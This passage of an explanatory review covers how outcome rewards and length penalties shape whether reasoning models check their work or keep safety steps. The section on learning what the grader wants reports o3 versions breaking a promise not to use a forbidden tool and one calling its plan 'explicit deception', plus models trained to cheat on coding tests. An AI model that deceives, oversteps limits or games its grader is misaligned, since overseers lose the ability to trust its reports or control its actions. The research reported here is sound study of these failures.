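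Across all five models, single agents caught a larger share of the cases than teams, by 24.1 percentage points. This gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether any had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after also adjusting for whether any had tried to fix it. Skipped tests therefore seem to explain part of the gap, and failure to act on bad results seems to explain a larger part. This split is approximate because agents can't try to fix harm that none of them has noticed. The researchers also didn't control these behaviours, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

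Inability doesn't explain the missing tests well, because the same models tested more often when they worked alone. The programmers may not have disobeyed any instructions either. Each had a module to write, and testing the whole system was not part of that task, so the omission is visible only when looking at the team as a whole.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 percentage points over the ordinary team, which roughly closed the gap. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 31.8 points. The specification alone helped less and did not lead to more testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own modules. Having agents review one another's work or telling every programmer to take responsibility did not reliably help, perhaps because agents can still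 leave a check to others when they all share responsibility for it.

The results were weaker on a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points. A safety lead alone made no reliable difference, but the lead and the document together recovered 8.5 points. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap, and the teams rarely noticed any harm. All the models in the study were versions of Claude. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a team's record on one task did not reliably predict its behaviour on the other.

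## What rewarding only the final answer teaches

An agent's log can show that the agent skipped a check, but not what taught it to do so. Rewarding only the final answer is an obvious possible cause, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model checked it.

### How an outcome reward changes a model

One common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* sets out in detail. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. The method then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

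advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose six of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The same advantage applies to every part of an attempt, so training reinforces a successful attempt's errors and irrelevant remarks as much as its sound steps.

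*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) includes a flawed solution by a small model trained with rewards for only the final answer. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5. Testing the corner (3, 3) would have exposed the mistake, because y can be at most 0 when x is 3. But the final answer was right, so an attempt like this gets the same reward as one that finds the square and tests its corners.

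### When a check affects the reward

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens most often on easy problems. In the earlier example of checking, the model errs 1% of the time on an easy problem and 41% on a hard one, and a check repairs 80% of errors. If four of the eight attempts include a check, all eight will be right about 95% of the time on the easy problem, but only 9% on the hard one.

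Training on the easy problem therefore does little to preserve the check. Even when one attempt fails, there is a one-in-six chance that it included a check, and the update then makes checking less likely. On the hard problem, 92% of attempts with a check are right, compared with 59% of those without one. Checks appear mostly in successful attempts, so the same reward makes them more common.

This is probably part of why DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew longer during training. In early 2025 its developers reported that a version trained only by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers, began to re-examine its earlier steps, though nobody had rewarded this directly. The report doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from checking, since longer reasoning also lets a model try other approaches.

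*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation to keep account of such changes. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, such as a check, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's share = f(1 − f)(w₁ − w₀)

where f is the share of attempts with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average factors by which an update multiplies the probability of attempts with and without it. Suppose half the attempts include a check, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.02 and that of the others by 0.98. The share of attempts with a check rises by one percentage point. If only 1% of attempts include a check, the same difference between the factors adds just 0.04 of a point. A useful check can therefore stay rare for a long time if the model seldom writes it at the start.

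### A shortcut that is often right

The same study tested what a model learns when a shortcut often leads to the right answer. The researchers gave a very small model, with half a billion parameters, multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. They prompted it to work out the answer step by step, but also mentioned the option that "another person" had suggested. They rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models in each condition. They then tested all the models with suggestions that were always wrong.

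Some models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. One of the three models trained with suggestions that were right half the time did this, as did two of the three in each of the 75% and 90% groups. No model did so if its training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or if it was trained without suggestions. The models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the test sums correctly when the test also had none, so a model of this size could learn the arithmetic.

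In detour terms, the suggestion invites a direct response and the calculation is the necessary step. At 50%, a model that always follows the suggestion earns about half the reward it could earn by calculating. The model that did so had settled on a strategy that scored worse even in its own training, much as a solver gets stuck at a local minimum. Training lasted only 100 updates, so it might have started calculating later. Identical settings also led to different outcomes, which suggests that chance plays a large part in which habit a model learns.

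However, the study measured only the answers. A model may have written out the sum correctly and still chosen the suggested option, in which case it failed to use the step rather than skipped it.

Training encourages shortcuts even more strongly when the reward doesn't require a correct answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, examined training that rewards an attempt for agreeing with the majority of other attempts, so developers don't have to collect correct answers. Accuracy often improved at first, then dropped sharply as models began giving the same final answer to whole batches of problems. A model that did this would receive very little reward if the reward were for correctness. Ye and colleagues largely prevented the collapse by excluding the final answer from the update, so that training could change only the reasoning before it. With Qwen2.5-7B, their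 full method averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, close to the 43.9% from training on correct answers.

### Does the answer still depend on the reasoning?

Rewarding correct answers might make a model rely more on its written steps, or it might let the model neglect them. In April 2026, Yu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on each of 40 tasks, which included geometry, small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. They gave the reasoning two scores.

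Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how far the answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. A score near 0 means that the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

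Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers removed the answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it:

SR = 1 if both readings produce the same answer, and 0 if they differ

They then averaged this over many problems. A chain can pass the test with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

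Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Neither score fell on most tasks, but higher accuracy did not always mean that the reasoning mattered more. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, for example, accuracy rose while the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions. The training had no length penalty, although a limit of 1,024 tokens may have discouraged very long solutions.

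To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers trained more copies to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the copies that reasoned, finishing 5 percentage points ahead on average. Where either score had ended high, the copies trained with reasoning finished 18 points ahead.

On the low-scoring tasks, then, the model could have reached the same accuracy without some of the steps it wrote. Like other written steps that don't affect the answer, these aren't by themselves evidence that the model skipped necessary ones.

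Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Among tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell on 63%. The 50-point threshold isn't sharp, though. When the researchers used the same training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet causal importance still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the idea that an outcome reward strengthens reasoning when a model can't get the answer without it. But the researchers used the solution with the wrong triangle, which comes from this experiment, to illustrate how training made the reasoning clearer and more detailed, so reasoning can evidently become more influential and easier to follow without becoming sound.

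Model size also made a difference. Most tasks ended with low scores on both measures with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Sufficiency generally improved with the 7-billion version, but causal importance still ended close to zero on some tasks.

### Two remedies

If a model rarely writes useful steps, an outcome reward has little to strengthen. Scores before training partly predicted scores after it, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues therefore took eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero and first fine-tuned the model on the reasoning, without the final answers, from a few solutions by OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. They then applied reinforcement learning as before, with these approximate results.

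| Worked solutions | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. This is the study's best evidence that a model rewarded only for its final answer can learn to leave out necessary steps. The model trained on the reward alone stopped improving while doing almost no real reasoning, yet it could do much better once it had seen how to write the steps. But it may have been unable to perform those steps before it saw the worked solutions. In that case the solutions gave it a new ability, and the reward had not taught it to skip anything.

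The second remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or reward = score for the answer + β × CIR

Setting α or β to 1 generally raised both scores, whichever was in the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that deleted any paraphrase of the question, and the gains persisted.

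More concrete steps were not always correct. One model trained with the causal-importance reward wrote a binary number containing eight 1s and then reported 16. Unlike the worked solutions, the added scores did not show the model how to do the tasks, which probably explains why accuracy did not improve.

Rewarding causal importance could discourage checking. Suppose a solution of 100 tokens has a CIR of 0.4, and the model adds a 100-token check that confirms the answer and leaves its probability unchanged. The check's tokens add nothing to the sum but double the length, so the score falls to 0.2. With β set to 1, the model loses 0.2 of reward, five times the 0.04 that a typical check was worth in the earlier example about checking. Rewarding sufficiency would not penalise the check, but it would not reward it either, because the reader can already get the answer without it. Neither remedy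 therefore solves the problem of checks that usually pass. Scoring the checks themselves would require a process reward.

### Learning what the grader wants

The habits described so far could develop in a model that knows nothing about how training scores it. A model that knows something about its grader, the program that scores its attempts, might skip a step because it expects the grader not to check for that step. This is hard to detect, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

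Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, then

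gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences. Telling the models only what the grader liked would have been ambiguous, because users could reasonably be expected to like the same thing. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, but it was less successful with the model trained to please users.

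They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

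One experiment comes closer to testing whether models skip safety steps. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

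| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version had broken the promise at nearly the same rate, a little above 87%. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed its behaviour very little, and far less than learning that the grader rewarded honesty did. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word and that the grader would mark this as a failure. It then called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

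Using a forbidden tool resembles dismissing an employee without authorisation, because in both cases the agent reaches the goal by ignoring a limit on its actions. The experiment did not count checks, so its result is less direct evidence about them. The documents also described dilemmas much like the one in the test, and the versions of o3 were not the one that OpenAI released. A follow-up experiment could teach one copy of the model that the grader reads the whole log and another that the grader looks only at the result, then compare how many checks each makes. If the numbers were the same, seeking the grader's approval could not be the main reason for the missing checks.

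Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

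Models trained with outcome rewards may not always learn to follow their graders. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course, on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result.

### Habits that work on many tasks

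Variety in training may help explain why some models learn this and others don't. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which seeking reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough.

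If 1,000 updates cover 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind has ten chances to earn a reward, while a strategy that works on all of them has 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards and checking an answer before submitting it are both strategies that work on every kind of task, so more varied training could lead to more omissions or to fewer.

The outcome should depend on what the graders can detect. Checking increases a model's reward on every kind of task if graders usually catch the errors that a check would have prevented, but a model can earn the same reward without checking if they accept a convincing final report. The latter would fit Greenblatt's experience with coding agents, which tended to skip the parts of a job that a program could not easily test.

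## What penalising length removes

An outcome reward scores a correct attempt the same with or without a check, so adding a length penalty favours the shorter attempt. Developers use length penalties because long reasoning is slow and expensive, and because many models keep writing well after they have an answer. The simplest penalties risk discouraging checks, because they lower the reward as much for a check that happens to find no error as for a sentence of the same length that adds nothing.

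### How developers penalise length

In the formulas below, L is the number of tokens in an attempt, and a wrong answer earns 0 unless stated otherwise. The bluntest method is a hard cut-off:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and L ≤ L_max, and 0 otherwise

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, describe a method of this kind that lowers the limit in stages as training goes on.

A graded penalty charges for every token. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, a correct answer earns

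reward = 1 − γL

where γ is a small number. The same paper warns that mixing the two goals this simply often lowers performance. LEASH charges only for length above a target, L_t:

reward = r − λ × max(0, L/L_t − 1)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the result stays between −1 and 1. The training program raises λ while the model's average length exceeds the target and lowers it afterwards. A wrong answer already gets the minimum of −1, so extra length can't lower its reward. A correct answer at three times the target length can also get −1 if λ reaches its maximum of 1.

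Other penalties compare an attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, use only the correct attempts for this comparison. The length part of their reward is

reward = 1 − α × σ((L − mean length) / standard deviation)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an attempt of average length. If a question has two correct attempts, they earn the same pair of rewards whether they differ by five tokens or 5,000. The pressure to be shorter therefore never ends, however short the attempts become.

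A length penalty can also adapt to difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises length only as an attempt approaches the maximum, and multiplies the penalty on correct attempts by sᵏ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the question and k is a constant. With k = 1, if the model solves a question in two of eight attempts, those two receive a quarter of the full penalty.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, instead consider where in the reasoning the tokens fall. They separate checks of intermediate steps, which a model makes while it is still working towards an answer, from rechecks of an answer it has already reached. Only the rechecks cost anything:

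reward = 1 − βT

where T is the number of tokens between the first appearance of the final answer and the end of the reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a similar penalty, equal to the share of the tokens that come after the first correct answer.

### When both answers are correct

Suppose attempt A reaches the right answer in 4,000 tokens and stops. Attempt B reaches the same answer in 4,000 tokens, then uses another 500 on a check that confirms it.

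| Penalty | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Graded, γ = 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Graded above a target of 4,000, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Relative to the other correct attempt, α = 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Graded, γ = 0.0001, scaled by a solve rate of 25% | 0.90 | 0.8875 |
| Only after the answer, β = 0.0002 | 1 | 0.90 |

The comparison depends on the coefficients. The value of γ is invented, while the values of λ, α and β come from the studies. With these values, the penalty designed to protect the derivation penalises a final check most heavily, because it applies only to what comes after the answer.

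These differences can matter more than their size suggests, because GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are correct and four of them include the check. With an outcome reward alone, every advantage is zero. With the penalty in the last row, the four attempts without the check have an advantage of 1 and the four with it have −1. Chang and colleagues show that β nearly cancels out in such a group, so a penalty a tenth as large would discourage checking almost as strongly.

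In a group with some wrong answers, correctness still affects the advantages more than length does. If three correct attempts include the check, three correct attempts omit it, and two attempts are wrong, the advantages are about 0.45 for the checked attempts, 0.70 for the unchecked ones and −1.72 for the wrong ones. Training then makes both kinds of correct attempt more probable, though it favours the unchecked ones. Chang and colleagues therefore chose a training method that uses only groups with both correct and wrong answers. Without this restriction, the length penalty would make easy questions train the model not to check, when they would otherwise have no effect on checking.

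### What disappears from the text

Li and colleagues tracked three kinds of expression while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with LEASH. They treated "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider" as signs of rethinking, "first" and "step" as signs of planning, and "so" and "therefore" as signs of summing up. The table gives averages per response on problems from AIME, the mathematics competition, and the last two columns convert these averages to rates.

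| Expressions | Before | After | Before, per 1,000 tokens | After, per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 9.38 | 3.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Planning | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.80 | 1.48 |
| Summing up | 63.5 | about 26 | 3.76 | 4.19 |

Rethinking expressions fell to 3.62, then rose to 3.69 by the end. Li and colleagues interpret this rise as the model restoring some necessary reflection, but 0.07 is too small a change to show that. Planning expressions fell throughout.

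Responses shrank from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens over the same period, so the rate of rethinking per token hardly changed. The penalty seems to have reduced rethinking roughly in proportion to everything else, and planning by slightly more. The model still made far fewer rechecks per problem than before. Word counts can't show whether it made too few, because that depends on how many of the remaining steps needed one. The words are also imperfect signs of rethinking and planning, since "wait" may introduce a new approach and "first" may refer to the first equation.

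Training also shortened the reasoning more than the penalty required. With a target of 4,000 tokens, average length on the training problems settled near 2,000, although there was no extra reward for going below the target. A model that learns to write less on problems where it used to exceed the target may also write less on problems where it was already under it.

Penalties on text after the answer can have the more specific effect of removing verification. In one example from *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer to an AIME problem and then verified it seven times. After being fine-tuned on solutions without a closing summary and then trained with the penalty, the model gave the same answer without verifying it.

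### The case that the lost checks were redundant

Six of those seven verifications were surely unnecessary, and there is evidence that this is typical. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the passages in which reasoning models reviewed their work on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these passages were rechecks, and most of the others were changes of approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. Models also reviewed their work most often on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME, so reviewing was not limited to difficult problems.

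The researchers then built a system that detects when the model starts a recheck and looks up similar past rechecks. If those almost never found an error, the system prompts the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

Chang and colleagues found much the same at the end of the reasoning. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's first complete answer matched its final answer 95.78% of the time. Across six sets of problems, about 40% of the reasoning in correct solutions came after the answer had stopped changing.

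Yu and colleagues went further by directly penalising reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm". Penalising both reflection and length raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and shortened its responses by 53.1%. The reflection penalty alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and the length penalty alone raised it by 1.4. If the model had depended heavily on what followed those words, penalising them should have lowered its accuracy. Yu and colleagues say the method permits more reflection on complex problems, but in their formula the weight on reflection triples, from 0.05 to 0.15, as an attempt uses more reflection words.

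These results show that models recheck far more than they need to. They are weaker evidence that a model can stop rechecking safely. If 5% of rechecks find an error and a solution contains ten independent rechecks, about 40% of solutions contain at least one that finds an error. Long and colleagues avoid this problem by suppressing only the kinds of recheck that have rarely found errors, whereas a length penalty does not use that information.

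The tail that Chang and colleagues penalise also consists, by definition, of rechecks that didn't change the answer. If a recheck finds an error and changes the answer, the tail starts after the correction, so the recheck isn't penalised. This is fairer than penalising every token, but the model has to decide whether to recheck before it knows the result. If the model is usually right, the penalties for rechecks that find no error can outweigh the reward from the occasional one that does.

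Wrong solutions also had long tails, averaging 42.5% of the reasoning. The rechecks in these tails were ineffective rather than redundant, because the model missed an error. Removing them does not lower accuracy, but better checks might have raised it.

Some of the reported gains in accuracy also arise because shorter responses fit within the token limit. Chang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, and 23.2% of the untrained model's unfinished responses already contained the right answer. The model scored 19.2% on AIME 2024 before training and 29.0% afterwards. But the untrained model scored 30.0% when Yu and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens, and 31.4% when Li and colleagues allowed about 32,000. The penalty apparently taught the model to finish in time, which is useful, but there is little sign that it reasoned better.

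### Would a benchmark notice a missing check?

*Correct, Concise and Complete* compares several penalties on Qwen3-8B. All the training runs had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, so the run with no other restriction serves as a control.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 68.5% | 8,298 |
| 16,000-token limit only | 94.0% | 67.0% | 7,633 |
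| Cut-off lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens | 93.4% | 55.5% | 5,434 |
| Graded penalty above 8,000 tokens | 93.4% | 58.9% | 5,954 |
| Relative to other attempts | 92.2% | 50.2% | 4,583 |
| Only after the first correct answer | 94.0% | 63.9% | 6,349 |

The penalties barely lowered these models' scores on MATH-500, but the same models lost up to 18 points on AIME 2025. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model. A fixed penalty per step lowered its MATH-500 score by 2 points and its AIME 2024 score by 7.3, relative to the same training without a penalty. An adaptive penalty per step raised both scores slightly while cutting average length by about a third, so penalising length does not always reduce accuracy.

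These figures do not show which steps were lost, because a model that runs out of permitted length may cut its derivation as well as its checks. The last row of the table is more informative because the penalty there applied only to text after the first correct answer. That model had first learned from short correct solutions, which left it at 66.1% on AIME 2025. After training with the penalty, its accuracy fell another 2.2 points, which should not have happened if text after the first correct answer never helped. This hints that late checks sometimes matter but does not prove it, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

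The loss of a check that prevents an error in one answer out of 100 would be even harder to detect. Researchers who tested two models on separate questions would need roughly 9,500 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 93%. Using the same questions for both models and sampling many answers reduces that number, but most of these benchmarks have 500 questions or fewer. An improvement elsewhere, such as more responses finishing in time, could also offset the loss in the average score.

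Larger samples would not show whether a model has lost checks that mathematics never requires. AIME problems never require the solver to check for permission to continue, so a model could stop checking for authorisation without scoring lower. A suitable test would include a small share of tasks on which the obvious answer fails a condition, and would count, before and after training, how often the model looks for that condition.

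### Is shorter reasoning less safe?

Mathematics scores can't measure some behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested several ways of making models reason more briefly. It used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was safe. It also used AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and FaithEval, which asks questions that the supplied text can't answer, to see whether a model admits this or makes something up. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

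| Version | Safe responses on HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed on AgentHarm | Truthful answers on FaithEval | Reasoning tokens on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 505 |
| Told to "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 648 |

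L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model respect a length given in the prompt. Both versions became noticeably less safe, although they were slightly better at identifying questions that had no answer. TokenSkip removes tokens judged unimportant. Zeng and colleagues' own method trains the model on pairs of responses in which the better one is also shorter, to make it more likely to produce responses of that kind.

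Length alone does not explain these results. L1-Max and TokenSkip reasoned at nearly the same length, but L1-Max lost 10.8 points on HarmBench and TokenSkip only 3.5. The instruction to be concise made the model's reasoning on harmful requests longer, and safety still fell. With 400 requests, a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance, but a loss of 10 is less likely to be. QwQ-32B-Preview also lost 10 points after a different kind of shortening.

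Zeng and colleagues present their preference training as proof that reasoning can be shortened without losing much safety. The training shortened the chain of thought by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks, while HarmBench safety fell by 3.8 points. However, the model's reasoning grew longer on AIME and shrank by only 5% on the harmful requests. The model may have stayed safer partly because training barely shortened its reasoning on those requests.

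The same training had a more striking effect on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%, while reasoning on HarmBench fell from 1,378 tokens to 376. Shorter reasoning can therefore accompany safer behaviour, and may even result from it, since a model that decides to refuse has less to work out.

Smaller models did worse on FaithEval. L1-Exact reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's truthful answers on it from 51.0% to 34.6% and cut its reasoning from 1,125 tokens to 395. This looks more like a skipped check, because the model has to work out whether the text contains an answer before giving one. Thinkless, another method, caused a similar drop on a different small model but made its reasoning longer, so shorter reasoning can't explain every case.

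### Lost deliberation or damage from retraining?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two mechanisms but test neither. A model with less room to reason might stop before it considers the harm. Alternatively, retraining might undo some of the changes that earlier safety training made to the model's weights, regardless of whether the reasoning gets shorter.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) makes the first mechanism less likely. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied four open models, including Qwen3-8B, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token whether it would eventually refuse. The classifier ranked a refusal above a compliance 84% to 95% of the time. This predictability alone doesn't show that the later reasoning is useless, because many requests are clearly harmful or harmless from the start.

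The researchers therefore also kept the first 20% of the reasoning fixed and had the model continue from there several times. The continuations usually led to the same decision. Some reasoning swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the response.

The most direct comparison is to turn reasoning off altogether, which changed the usual decision on at most 30% of requests. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones when it reasoned. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Because Qwen3-8B refused more harmful requests without reasoning, losing some of its reasoning is a poor explanation for L1's ten-point drop on that model. This isn't conclusive, because the two studies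 used different requests and shortened reasoning might have a different effect from none.

There is clearer evidence that retraining alone can make a model less safe. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, although the examples were meant to lower it. Training on mathematics with a length penalty could therefore plausibly cause some of the same harm. But retraining can't explain why the instruction to be concise appeared to lower safety, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights.

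To test whether retraining or missing deliberation makes a model less safe, researchers could train two copies of it on the same problems, with a length penalty for only one, and also cut short the original model's reasoning without retraining it. A loss of safety in both trained copies would suggest that retraining is a cause, and a loss in the original model when its reasoning is cut short would suggest that missing deliberation is.

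### Leaving out the harm assessment

Even if most reasoning about safety has little effect, one particular sentence may still be worth keeping. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) found that reasoning models recognised harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, but still fulfilled them. One small model, told to consider harm first, reasoned that a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical and illegal, then wrote it because the user had asked for it.

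The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples. Each example contains a restatement of the request, then a sentence on whether it is harmful and why, and then either a refusal or a solution to the problem. They also trained versions with one part missing from every example. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests and, in brackets, refusals of harmless ones.

| Training examples | R1-7B | R1-8B |
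|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 82.2% (0%) | 83.5% (0.4%) |
| Full structure | 14.3% (31.6%) | 4.8% (14%) |
| Without the harm assessment | 31.5% (18.8%) | 15.6% (19.8%) |
| Without restating the request | 1.7% (20.4%) | 1.6% (14%) |

Leaving out the assessment more than doubled harmful compliance on R1-7B and more than tripled it on R1-8B. Leaving out the restatement reduced harmful compliance, so the increase can't be explained by a missing step alone. On R1-7B, the version without the assessment also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it had partly become more willing to comply with any request. On R1-8B, the version without the assessment complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, so the assessment seems to have helped that model tell the two apart.

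However, most of the improvement did not depend on the assessment. Training without it still achieved about three-quarters of the full reduction in harmful compliance on R1-7B and 86% on R1-8B. The models trained without it also learned from different examples, so the experiment does not show what deleting the sentence from a trained model's reasoning would do.

The benefit may not carry over to models that already have safety training. Ri and colleagues tested R1-ACT, another method that teaches a model to assess harm before answering. It made three of their four models comply with harmful requests more often, and made all four refuse harmless requests more often.

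Where assessing harm helps, it takes few tokens. The models trained by In and colleagues used an average of only 69 tokens per query, so a response can be short and still include a necessary step. But a length penalty applied during training on mathematics would discourage the assessment, because no mathematics problem is harmful and the assessment would add tokens without ever changing the reward. None of these studies trained a model to assess harm and then applied a length penalty to see whether the model kept assessing it.

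## Training models to check and to backtrack

A model must already make a check in at least some attempts before an outcome reward can strengthen it or a length penalty can remove it. Developers who want more checking and backtracking can train models on examples of them or reward them directly. The model may then check and backtrack only on the tasks it trained on. It may also write something that looks like a check but has no effect on what it does next.

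### Showing the search as well as the solution

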